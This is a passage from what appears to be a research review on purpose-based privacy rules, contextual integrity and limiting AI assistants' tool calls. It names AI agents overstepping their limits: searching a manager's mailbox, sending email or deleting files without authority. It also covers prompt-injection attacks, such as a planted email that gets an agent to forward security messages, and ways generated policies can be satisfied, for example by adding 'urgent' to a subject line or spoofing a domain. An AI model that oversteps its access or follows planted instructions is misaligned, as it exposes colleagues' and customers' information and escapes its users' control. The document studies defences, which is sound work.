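LeFevre and colleagues also avoid false declarations by inferring the purpose from the application that sends the query. This works well if each program has one job. The bookseller's shipping program always needs names and addresses for the same reason, and it never needs card numbers. A company could do the same with an agent that only drafts follow-up emails by giving it its own credentials and a fixed purpose. A general office assistant serves many purposes, so the company can't infer the purpose of a query from the fact that the assistant sent it.

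## When is an action done for a purpose?

A workflow lists the steps that belong to a purpose, but not why they belong. Tschantz and colleagues tried to explain this in 2011 with a planning account of purpose, in which an action is for a purpose if the actor chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. So if the office assistant looks up a complaint, that step can be for the follow-up email even if no designer foresaw it, as long as it was part of the assistant's plan for writing the email.

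Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, relate acting for a purpose to the work of two philosophers. Richard Taylor distinguished an action's effects, which it actually brings about, from its purpose, the effect the actor wanted. Michael Bratman described an intention as an action someone plans to take while trying to satisfy their desires. Taylor did not formalize his view, and formal work on Bratman's theory has mostly dealt with whether an action is rational.

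Organisations need a definition of acting for a purpose because their privacy policies contain both only-for and not-for rules. In 2005, Bank of America had an only-for rule that let employees access customer information only for business purposes. Yahoo's 2010 policy had a not-for rule against using the content of people's emails for marketing. To enforce either kind, an auditor must work out whether an action was for the named purpose. If it was, the action complies with an only-for rule but violates a not-for rule.

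### Why necessity is too strong

An action can be for a purpose even if the purpose doesn't require it. Tschantz and colleagues show this with the case of a physician who can't reach a diagnosis without sending the patient's record to one of two specialists. Either specialist would do, so the physician doesn't need to send it to a particular one. Yet whichever specialist the physician chooses, sending the record is for the diagnosis.

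They use a weaker condition called non-redundancy, which they take from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. An action is redundant if the actor's sequence of actions would still achieve the goal with that action removed and the rest unchanged. Sending the record to the first specialist was not redundant, because without it the physician would have had no diagnosis. It would have been redundant if the physician could already see the answer on an X-ray.

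Suppose the office assistant can find the customer's address in the contact record or on an old invoice. Opening either one serves the purpose of sending the follow-up email, though neither is necessary. If the assistant opens the contact record and then the invoice, the second look-up is redundant because the assistant already has the address. So whether an action is for a purpose can depend on what the actor has already done.

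Many purposes can also be satisfied to different degrees. A company never finishes marketing, for example, and some diagnoses are better than others. Tschantz, Datta and Wing therefore call an action non-redundant if removing it would leave the purpose less well satisfied (*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, the conference version of their 2012 work). A second opinion is non-redundant if it improves the diagnosis, even when the physician could have made one without it.

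### Purposes that are never achieved

A physician can order a medical test for the purpose of diagnosis even if the test fails to produce one. The planning account allows for this, as long as the action had some chance of success and the actor was trying to achieve the purpose. Tschantz and colleagues contrast this account with the view they find in earlier work on enforcement, that an action is for a purpose only if it furthers that purpose.

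They tested the two views in an online survey and analysed the answers of 187 people, after excluding 20 who got basic facts about the stories wrong. Participants read a hospital's rule that staff may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for the purpose of treating that patient. They then read four versions of a story in which a case worker shares a record, and judged whether the case worker had obeyed the rule.

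| Case worker's sole goal | Specialist's treatment | Obeyed the rule | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| Treating the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
| Reducing the hospital's costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| Reducing the hospital's costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

Changing the goal moved the share who answered "obeyed" by more than 70 percentage points, while changing the outcome moved it by 7 points at most. This is strong evidence against the older view. However, every story mentioned a plan, which may have prompted people to think about planning. The survey supports the link between purpose and planning, but it doesn't test the formal version's stricter conditions, because the stories stated a single goal outright and never included a redundant or second-best action.

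About a fifth of the participants thought the case worker had obeyed the rule even when the goal was to reduce costs. Tschantz and colleagues found from the written explanations that some of these participants had judged the action by what somebody planning for treatment would have done, regardless of the case worker's real motive. They also mention the Knobe effect, a finding from experimental philosophy that people tend to call a bad side effect intended even if the actor wasn't aiming at it. People might therefore see violations of a not-for rule where there are none under the planning account.

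### A purpose as a reward function

To make the account precise, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of choosing actions step by step when their results are partly random. It has five parts:

$$m = \langle S, A, t, r, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ is the set of actions. The function $t$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $r$ gives the reward for taking an action in a state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

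Each purpose $p$ has its own reward function $r^p$, where $r^p(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies the purpose. A plan is a strategy $\sigma$, which assigns an action to every state. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the expected total of the discounted rewards:

$$V(\sigma, s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, r^p(s_i, \sigma(s_i))\right]$$

A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value from any state. The set of optimal strategies is $\text{opt}(r^p)$.

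Discounting already rules out many redundant actions, because an unnecessary step delays the reward and so lowers the value of the plan. But it can't rule out pointless actions after the last reward, when there is nothing left to delay. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called "Stop", which ends the activity and earns nothing, and keep only the optimal strategies that stop in time:

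$$\text{nopt}(r^p) = \{\sigma \in \text{opt}(r^p) : \text{no } \sigma' \in \text{opt}(r^p) \text{ satisfies } \sigma' \prec \sigma\}$$

The expression $\sigma' \prec \sigma$ means that $\sigma'$ takes the same actions as $\sigma$ but stops sooner in at least one possible run. The set $\text{nopt}(r^p)$ contains the optimal non-redundant strategies. Tschantz and colleagues prove that it is never empty for a model with finitely many states and actions.

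If no strategy in this set would lead to an action, the action was not for the purpose. If at least one would, the action could have been for the purpose, and it was if the actor was planning for that purpose. This version of the account covers actions, and *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, extends it to the use of information.

### The follow-up email

Suppose the office assistant plans only for the purpose of producing a good draft, with a discount factor of 0.9. Reading the contact record earns nothing in itself, but it lets the assistant write a draft worth 10. The assistant could also search the private customer history before it writes. Discounting reduces the reward for the draft to 9 if drafting is the second action, and to 8.1 if it is the third.

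| Plan | Reward for the draft | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Read the contact record, then draft | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Read the contact record, search the history, then draft, when the history adds nothing | 10 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Read the contact record, search the history, then draft, when the history improves the draft | 12 | 0.81 × 12 = 9.72 |

If the history adds nothing, the search lowers the value of the plan from 9 to 8.1, so the search is not done for the purpose. If the history raises the reward to 12, the plan with the search is worth 9.72 and becomes the best plan, so the search counts as done for the purpose.

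The assistant may not know in advance whether the history will help. Let $q$ be the probability that it raises the reward from 10 to 12. The search belongs to the best plan if

$$0.81\,(10 + 2q) > 9$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 0.56. With a 60 per cent chance, the plan is worth about 9.07. The search is then for the purpose even in the 40 per cent of cases where it turns up nothing useful.

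The assistant might also search the history after it has saved the draft. This plan still earns a reward of 9, because the late search delays nothing, so it is in $\text{opt}(r^p)$. But it is not in $\text{nopt}(r^p)$, because the assistant could have stopped earlier and earned the same reward.

If the purpose is to produce a draft, sending the email is redundant for the same reason. If the company instead describes the purpose as following up with the customer, sending the email would earn its own reward and could be part of the best plan. The result depends heavily on the wording of the purpose.

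### Overreach that helps the task

The test rules out access that is useless for the task but permits overreach that helps with it. The calculation for the email would be the same if the assistant searched the manager's mailbox instead of the customer history. Most of the overreach that Cao and colleagues recorded appeared to serve the task, so a rule that access must be only for the follow-up email might not prevent much of it.

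The search's only drawback in this example is the delay. An extra step is worthwhile only if it increases the reward by a factor of more than $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the search has to improve the draft by more than 11 per cent, but if $\gamma$ is 0.99, just over 1 per cent is enough. A realistic $\gamma$ for an agent may be even closer to 1, since a search can take only a few seconds.

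For people, the time a search takes can be a restraint. Tschantz and colleagues describe a physician who has access to the medical records of a whole region but may use them only for treatment. In a quiet moment, the physician could read the record of someone who might one day become a patient, or study medical literature that would help with every patient.

Tschantz and colleagues calculated when reading the record would be a better plan than studying. If a typical person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next patient, reading the record has to improve that person's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. At a small practice, where the chance is 1 in 100, the figure is about 97. A hospital could adopt a simple rule that physicians shouldn't read a person's record unless that person is much more likely than average to need care.

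The physician does not act on curiosity because there is something better to do with the time. An agent can read a record in a second, so the same weighing of curiosity against other uses of time could favour reading it.

One remedy is to include the intrusion in the reward. If searching the history has a cost of $c$, the plan with the search is worth

$$9.72 - 0.9c$$

and any cost above 0.8 makes the plan without the search better again. But a large enough benefit can still outweigh the cost. If the history raised the reward for the draft to 20, the cost would have to be more than 8 to prevent the search. Someone also has to choose a cost for each source of information, and the reward no longer measures the purpose alone.

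The other remedy is a separate norm that removes the search from the actions available for the task. The plan worth 9 is then the best one, however useful the history might be. This limit is firmer, but the company needs a basis for deciding which actions to remove.

Purpose can't supply that basis, because the harm of an intrusion is usually a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the insurance, because he wouldn't set the fire if he were getting the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still set the fire if the car were going to be destroyed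 anyway.

The manager's privacy is like Alice's car. The assistant searches the mailbox for facts about the customer, and would still search for them if the manager's private messages were going to be exposed anyway. Exposing the messages is therefore not part of the assistant's purpose, so a rule based only on purpose doesn't cover it.

### Several purposes at once

So far the actor has had one purpose, but people and agents often have several. The easier case is when they consider their purposes one after another. Tschantz and colleagues imagine that Yahoo, which has promised not to contact children for marketing, renames its games website because the new name will be easier to market. It then tells the site's users, including children, about the change.

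The marketing decision led to the messages, but Tschantz and colleagues don't think Yahoo has broken its promise. They follow Bratman, who treats planning as a series of steps in which each decision limits the next. Yahoo chose the name for marketing and, once the name was settled, wrote to its users for customer service. On this view, an action is for the purpose the actor is pursuing at that step. This seems right unless Yahoo chose the new name to get an excuse for writing to children, in which case the messages would be part of the marketing plan.

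Judging whether an action is for a purpose is harder when the actor weighs several purposes in a single step. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a traveller from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and is invited to lecture at a Washington conference that will reimburse his travel. He would rather drive because it is cheaper, but he only has time to attend both events if he flies. Driving to an event scores 2, flying scores 1 and missing it scores 0.

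The traveller flies to both. With these scores alone, no weighting of the two purposes makes that better than driving to the more important event, so he must also place extra value on attending both. The conference could refuse to pay for his flight to Washington, because he would have driven there if he hadn't had the meeting. His employer is even less likely to pay for that flight, since he doesn't need to go to Washington to get to New York.

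One test is to ask what he would have done if he had ignored one of the purposes. Without the meeting he would have driven to Washington, and without the lecture he would have driven to New York. He would have taken neither flight without both purposes, so by this test each flight is for both. That makes the flight to New York partly for the lecture, but it seems wrong for the conference to help pay for it.

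Planning in steps doesn't help either. If the traveller considered New York first, he would decide to drive there and then have to turn down the lecture. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the flight to Washington is for the conference, under the constraint that it must not make him miss the meeting. They don't have a formal version of this idea, though it matches most people's intuition.

Ward and colleagues can account for some mixed purposes. In their example, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she would not donate for any one of these benefits alone. They count a set of outcomes as intended if guaranteeing all of them would make some alternative action just as good, and guaranteeing any smaller set would not. All three benefits therefore count as intended, but the charity's newsletter, which Alice also starts to receive,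 does not.

However, their definition covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole plan. It can show that the traveller adopted his plan in order to attend both events, but not which event each flight was for.

The same problem can arise with an office assistant. Suppose a salesperson asks for a follow-up email and a sales report in one request, and searching the customer history is worthwhile only because it helps a little with both. If the company allows access to the history only for reports, the search breaks that rule because it is also for the email. The assistant might have to handle the two tasks separately, and then it would not search the history for either.

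### Actors who do not plan optimally

Tschantz and colleagues accept that their account sets too high a standard for people, who rarely find the best plan. An honest but clumsy employee who takes an unnecessary step appears to violate an only-for rule. Someone who uses customer data for marketing but does it badly may appear to comply with a not-for rule, because a poor marketing plan isn't an optimal one.

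Tschantz and colleagues would like to replace the MDP with a better model of how people plan with limited information and time to think, but no complete theory of this existed when they wrote. They believe the core of the account would still hold with such a model, since a person can choose an action while planning for a purpose even if the plan is poor.

Agents don't plan optimally either, but they are much easier to experiment on. Ward and colleagues offer a second version of their definition that doesn't require knowing what the agent values. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. To find out why the office assistant searches the customer history, for example, the company could attach the relevant facts to the request. If the assistant no longer searches, it was probably looking for those facts.

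Ward and colleagues applied this definition to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This change means that, by the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

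The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence drew the model's attention to the text's subject. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original one if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. The test therefore still partly depends on the assumption of optimal planning.

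Tschantz and colleagues note that the objection doesn't apply when an organisation uses the model in advance to work out what a rule should allow. A company could run the calculation for the follow-up email before the task begins, and permit only the calls that are part of a best plan. But it would need to know how much the customer history would improve the draft, which it couldn't tell from the salesperson's short request.

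## What do norms of information flow add to purpose?

Searching the manager's mailbox may well improve the office assistant's draft of the email, so a company that wants to prevent the search needs a reason other than the email's purpose. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, provides one. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the social setting the information comes from.

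*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so it is not the same as secrecy or sharing as little as possible. Tenants lose no privacy when they tell landlords about their finances, because that flow is appropriate. But most people don't ask their coworkers what they earn, and someone who reveals the details of a friend's troubled marriage breaks a norm even if no written rule forbids it.

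### Five parameters

A norm of this kind has five parameters. Three of them are people in their social roles, namely the sender, the recipient and the subject, who is the person the information is about. The fourth is the type of information. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information flows, such as consent, confidence or a legal requirement. Two of the office assistant's calls compare as follows:

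| Parameter | Reading the contact record | Searching the manager's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Sales department | Manager |
| Recipient | Salesperson | Salesperson |
| Subject | Customer | Customer |
| Information type | Contact details | Private remarks about the customer |
| Transmission principle | Open to staff who handle the account | In confidence |

A rule that considers only who is asking and which customer the information concerns would treat the two calls alike.

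The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter. Nissenbaum illustrates it with video cameras in public places. People can see a passer-by looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera, so the flow is no longer reciprocal, even if, as defenders of the cameras argue, any passer-by could see the same people. The mailbox search makes a similar change. When a salesperson asks the manager about a customer, the manager knows about the request and can decline it. If the assistant searches the mailbox instead, the manager may never know.

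The table simplifies the assistant's role by treating it as a go-between. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a discussion among researchers, including Nissenbaum, about how agents complicate the ideas of sender and recipient. For example, if an outside company runs the assistant's language model, that company may also receive the manager's messages, which is a separate flow that needs its own norm.

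### The purpose of the setting

A practice that breaches an established norm isn't necessarily wrong, because the norm may be bad or the new practice good. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the established norm, then compares it with the new practice in three layers: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes and values of the social context itself. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) describes a context's purpose as an explanation of why the context exists in society.

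Nissenbaum's main example is medical confidentiality. If patients fear that their employers will learn about their illnesses, they may lie to their physicians or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of healthcare as well as the interests of each patient. The same purpose can be a reason to share information against a patient's wishes, as when a physician reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

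Similarly, if salespeople's assistants can search managers' mail, managers may stop writing frankly about customers, and the company will make worse decisions. The planning calculation for the follow-up email counted only the effect of one search on one draft, while evaluating the norm means considering what happens if such searches become routine. This gives the company a reason to remove the search from the assistant's available actions, even when it would help with the task.

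The purpose of the task therefore differs from the purpose of the context, and the two can conflict. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a set of notes on a joint project by Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2019), describes a formal model of a context that resembles the Markov decision process in Tschantz's account of purpose. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) later made progress on how a context's purpose makes norms legitimate, but still found it unclear how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

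Purpose can also be part of a norm. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), a paper on software that prevents data leaks, treats purpose as a transmission principle. In its example, Bob may receive Alice's grades if he has a legitimate educational interest in them.

Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, wants a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded, because a company can get data by buying the company that has it, even if norms would have prohibited a flow between the two. A use parameter would also help with the office assistant. If the assistant reads a contact record for the follow-up email and later uses it to choose advertising targets, the use has changed even though the salesperson may still be the only recipient.

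### Norms as formulas

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) translates part of the theory into temporal logic, so that a program can check a flow against a set of norms. The norms are positive or negative, and can depend on what people have done or must do in the future.

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, developed a successor to this logic and used it to formalise the parts of two US laws that govern the transmission of information. A positive norm says that a flow may occur *if* a condition holds. For example, the health privacy law HIPAA allows a hospital to disclose a patient's information for treatment. A negative norm says that a flow may occur *only if* a condition holds. HIPAA allows the disclosure of psychotherapy notes only with the patient's authorization,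 apart from a few exceptions. The norms combine as follows:

$$\text{maysend}(p_1,p_2,m) = \Big(\bigvee_i \varphi_i^{+}\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_j \varphi_j^{-}\Big)$$

Here $p_1$ is the sender, $p_2$ the recipient and $m$ the message. The flow must satisfy at least one positive norm $\varphi^{+}$ and every negative norm $\varphi^{-}$, so violating a single negative norm rules out a flow even if several positive norms allow it.

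HIPAA and the financial privacy law GLBA have opposite defaults. HIPAA consists mostly of positive norms (58, against 7 negative ones and 19 exceptions), so it forbids anything it doesn't list. GLBA has only negative norms and exceptions, so it allows anything it doesn't rule out. A company has to choose between these defaults for its assistant. HIPAA's is safer when credentials are broad, but it blocks useful flows that nobody thought to list.

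For the office assistant, a negative norm could be: "A manager's private correspondence about a customer may pass to a salesperson only if the manager has agreed beforehand." If the message contains information of type $t$ about a person $q$, the norm in symbols is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{role}(p_1,\text{manager}) \wedge \text{role}(p_2,\text{salesperson}) \wedge \text{role}(q,\text{customer}) \\
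&\quad \wedge\; t \in \text{private correspondence} \;\Rightarrow\; \blacklozenge\,\text{agreed}(p_1,p_2,q,t)
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\blacklozenge$ means "at some time in the past". The formula contains all five parameters, with the manager's prior agreement as the transmission principle.

Suppose the company also has a positive norm that lets salespeople receive information about customers whose accounts they handle. The mailbox search satisfies this norm. But the manager hasn't agreed, so the search breaks the negative norm and the flow is not allowed. The formula has no term for how much the message would improve the draft, so that doesn't change the result. If the assistant asks first and the manager agrees, the flow is allowed.

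Even then, emailing the customer is another flow, with a different recipient. The manager's message might mention the discount the customer was promised and add that the company would lower the price further to keep the account. The email can include the discount, but the manager's agreement to tell the salesperson doesn't cover telling the customer that the company would go lower.

Norms about the future make it harder to decide whether an action complies. Barth and colleagues distinguish weak from strong compliance. An action complies weakly if it meets the norms' present conditions, given what has happened so far, even if it creates duties for later. It complies strongly if there is also some way to fulfil those duties. De Masellis and colleagues' monitor applies a similar test to a workflow.

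Suppose the company lets the assistant read an unreachable manager's message without the manager's agreement, as long as it notifies the manager within a day. HIPAA has a comparable rule for hospital directories. If a hospital can't offer a patient the chance to opt out, such as one in a coma, it must offer that chance once it becomes practicable. If the assistant can only save drafts, and so can't notify anyone, reading the message complies weakly but not strongly. A system that checks only for weak compliance would let the assistant take on a duty it can't fulfil.

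A program still can't check every condition. DeYoung and colleagues found that virtually all HIPAA clauses involve somebody's purpose or belief, and they rely on people to judge what type of information a message contains. The laws can also be unclear. HIPAA allows some disclosures for a stated purpose but doesn't make clear whether that purpose also limits how the recipient may later use the information. If it does, a physician who sends blood tests to a laboratory and forgets to list billing as a purpose could prevent the laboratory from charging for the analysis, and therefore from doing it.

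Writing down expected results makes mistakes in a set of norms easier to catch. *The VACCINE Framework* has experts list flows that the rules must allow and flows they must block, then compares the rules with both lists. For the office assistant, the first list might include reading the contact record, and the second might include exporting all customer records.

### From flows to actions

Agents take actions as well as pass on information, so *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the five parameters to actions in general. In one example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the head of department really approved it, which a filter that only looks for instructions in the email can't determine.

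They model an action as a flow from the source of a request, through the agent, to whatever the action affects. The table applies their version to two things the office assistant might do after writing the draft:

| Parameter | Meaning for an action | Sending the email | Deleting an old customer file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | Salesperson | Salesperson |
| Receiver | Who or what receives the result | Customer | File store |
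| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved | Customer | Customer, and colleagues who need the file |
| Information type | The action and any data it transfers | An email with order details | Deletion |
| Transmission principle | The authority for the action | Request for a draft only | Request for a draft only |

The extension works well for sending the email. The customer may be entitled to everything in it, so sending it might not violate an ordinary norm of disclosure. But it does violate the transmission principle, because the salesperson did not authorise the assistant to send anything.

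This version of the theory depends heavily on facts about authority, which an attacker can fake. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can supply a false value for any parameter, such as a made-up approval, and an agent that rejects every approval it can't verify will reject some real ones.

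Deletion is a harder case for the extension. Suppose the assistant finds two files on the customer and deletes the older one to avoid confusion. The transmission principle again shows that the assistant lacked authority. But the other parameters add little, because no information reaches anybody. We can enter "file store" as the receiver, but no social norms govern what information a file store may receive. The harm is that people who need the file can no longer get it.

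Norms of information flow cover part of this harm. Suppose the company must give customers a copy of their file within 30 days of a request. If the assistant deletes the only copy after a customer has asked for it, no later action can fulfil that duty, so the deletion fails the test of strong compliance. But if nobody has asked for the file, the deletion breaks no such norm. The company then needs rules about who is responsible for a record and how long to keep it, which come from record-keeping rather than privacy.

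For actions like this, the five parameters are a useful checklist for finding out who authorised what and who might be affected. They don't determine which deletions are acceptable. Nissenbaum's three layers of evaluation could still help the company choose, since they also apply to the interests and purposes that a record serves.

### Is it still the same theory?

In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that research on language models applies contextual integrity inadequately. Of the nine works they reviewed, only one used the theory's definition of privacy. The others measured leaks of sensitive data, data minimisation or compliance with rules. Most also treated a context as the setting of a single task, rather than as a part of social life with its own roles, values and ends. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object that existing work doesn't evaluate whether the norms are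 legitimate.

One of the nine works, which Bagdasarian co-wrote, restricts an agent to information relevant to its task and defines everything else as private. By that definition, the manager's message about the customer is relevant, and so not private, when the assistant is writing to that customer. A filter built on this definition could therefore let the message through, even though the norm of confidentiality protects it.

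Another of the nine works, *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024), takes its norms from the law. It draws on HIPAA's privacy rule for 269 norms that permit a flow and 40 that forbid one, uses GPT-4 to write an example case for each, and trains smaller models on these cases. The trained models were better than models prepared in other ways at judging whether real court cases complied with HIPAA. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that legal compliance doesn't guarantee privacy, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. DeYoung and colleagues had already cautioned that a "norm" in their logic need not match an appropriate social norm.

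One reply is that Fan and colleagues set out to judge legal compliance, for which the law is the right standard. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that the discrepancies don't make existing work obsolete. Nissenbaum also allows people to accept some of the theory's claims without the rest, and to leave out parameters that the setting already fixes. In a hospital, for instance, the subject is usually the patient.

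The problem is not limited to language models. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) note in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that quantitative studies of how people use computers also identify appropriate flows but rarely use the full theory to evaluate them. The theory itself may be part of the difficulty, since the review *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science* found that attempts to apply it had exposed many gaps. Some newer work comes closer to Nissenbaum's definition. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* scores whether systems share information when norms allow it as well as whether they withhold it when norms forbid it, so a system can't score well by keeping everything secret.

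More practically, people can evaluate the norms in advance, so the agent only has to compare each flow with the norms they chose. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* lists three possible results: the flow may conform to a norm, breach one, or fall into a gap that no norm covers. Only a breach or a gap calls for further evaluation, and the agent could stop and ask when it finds either.

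This reply works only if someone does the evaluation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian leave some of it to the agent, which would have to ask whether an action serves the user's interests and adequately protects third parties. Neither question covers the purposes of the context, which were the strongest argument for keeping the mailbox closed.

Data minimisation may still be a useful second test. In a talk that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Noah Apthorpe argued that data minimisation and norms of information flow can each catch abuses the other misses. An organisation can define its purpose so broadly that almost any data seems necessary, and norms may then show that the flow is inappropriate. An organisation can also use misleading design to make a questionable flow seem normal, and it then helps to ask whether the data is needed. The office assistant's calls could be required to pass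 both tests.

### Whose norms count?

Researchers often look for norms with a factorial vignette survey, which describes many short scenarios and varies the parameters systematically. The course handout *Contextual Integrity* gives the example of asking whether a professor may tell the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. Researchers can replace the chair with a parent, or remove the words "without the student's consent", to see how much each detail changes people's answers.

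A company could survey its staff about the office assistant in the same way. Four possible recipients, five types of information and three transmission principles would give 60 scenarios, and each employee could answer a random selection. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she did with Kirsten Martin as evidence that people are sensitive to all five parameters and interpret a question differently if it leaves some of them out. So asking employees whether they mind the assistant reading company mail wouldn't be very informative.

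The answers may also conflict. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe a survey of 500 people on 96 scenarios involving language models, in which judgements varied substantially between individuals as well as between contexts. An average doesn't show who disagrees. If 70 per cent of staff accept the mailbox search, the other 30 per cent may include every manager whose mail the assistant would read.

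People may also accept a practice because they have no choice. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider also describe interviews with 19 high school students, most of whom were comfortable with school software collecting their academic data. The researchers caution that this may partly reflect compliance, since students often have to use the software. Employees are in a similar position if their employer requires them to use an assistant.

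Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, presuming that they reflect a settled compromise between different interests, but acknowledges the criticism that they may simply favour the powerful. This presumption is a problem when a company can shape the norms itself. If a company lets its assistant search everyone's mail for a year, staff may come to expect it, and a survey at that point would partly measure a norm the company had created.

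Nissenbaum hopes that evaluating norms will expose such cases. But people can disagree about the evaluation because they disagree about what a context is for. In healthcare, some put prevention before cure and others don't. In the office, sales staff may think customer correspondence exists to win business, while managers also value a place to discuss customers frankly. A survey can reveal this disagreement, but it can't determine which view should prevail. Someone in the company has to decide, preferably together with the people whose messages are affected and before the assistant has access to the mail.

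## How can a user's request be turned into limits on tool calls?

A company can set some limits in advance, such as barring salespeople's AI assistants from searching managers' mail. Other limits depend on the request, so several research systems create a task certificate, which records the limits for that task, when the request arrives. In most of them, a language model interprets the request and proposes the limits, and ordinary software then checks each tool call against them.

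The software applies a limit the same way every time, whatever the agent has read. The model is less dependable because it can misunderstand the request or follow a planted instruction. The designs differ mainly in what they let the model see and how much they let it decide.

### Writing the policy before the agent reads anything

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a security policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts. In the prototype, the trusted context was the user's name, the date and time, the email addresses and mail categories in use, and the names of files and folders. It excluded the contents of emails and files because an outsider may have written them.

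For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. The agent may read untrusted material, since it often has to, but a program checks each call against the policy before it runs. If a call fails the check, the agent receives the written reason and can try something else.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses the same order for coding agents. The system sets a limit for the whole task before any text from the code repository or tool output is available, so planted text can't raise it.

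In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, Alice asks her agent to find unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The policy contains these two rules:

| Tool | May the agent use it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes | The sender contains "alice", the recipient contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent" |
| Delete an email | No | None |

The ban on deletion fits the request well, but the rule on sending matches it only roughly. That rule checks for the word "urgent" in the subject of the reply, so the agent can satisfy it by adding that word to any email. A reply with the subject "Re: server down" would fail, even if the problem was urgent. The rule also accepts "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would allow a message to someone@work.com.example.org.

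The written reason for the rule requires the recipient to be on the list of work addresses, but the rule itself does not. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to notice such differences. They also suggest replacing the text patterns with a simpler language for conditions.

They tested the prototype on 20 office and file-management tasks, with five trials of each:

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
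|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive (anything except deletion) | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive (no changes to anything) | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The restrictive policy stopped every task because every task involved writing something. Conseca did about as well as the permissive policy. The tasks that failed under Conseca included taking notes from emails for an agenda and summarising important emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that Conseca's policies blocked actions that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and their simple agent couldn't find another way. The agent couldn't reliably complete a task much like Alice's, with or without a policy.

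The table's last column comes from a test with one planted email, in which an employee asks for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This shows that a policy can distinguish between requests, but one planted message is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

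Like the designer of a fixed workflow, a policy writer that can't see untrusted material can't foresee a complaint that the office assistant will discover only when it opens the contact record. Trusting more context would give better policies, but even an email address could contain a planted instruction. Tsai and Bagdasarian therefore describe the lack of context as a fundamental limitation, which matters most for tasks whose steps nobody can foresee.

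Conseca also checks each call separately, so a policy that allows the agent to send one email to a colleague allows it to send a thousand.

### Certificates with separate fields

Zhu and Wang use a more structured document, which they call an intent certificate. The server creates it from the user's own message, and attachments, search results and the assistant's earlier answers can't add to it. For the follow-up email, the main fields might be:

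| Field | Purpose | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Request hash | Ties the certificate to one request | A digital fingerprint of the salesperson's message |
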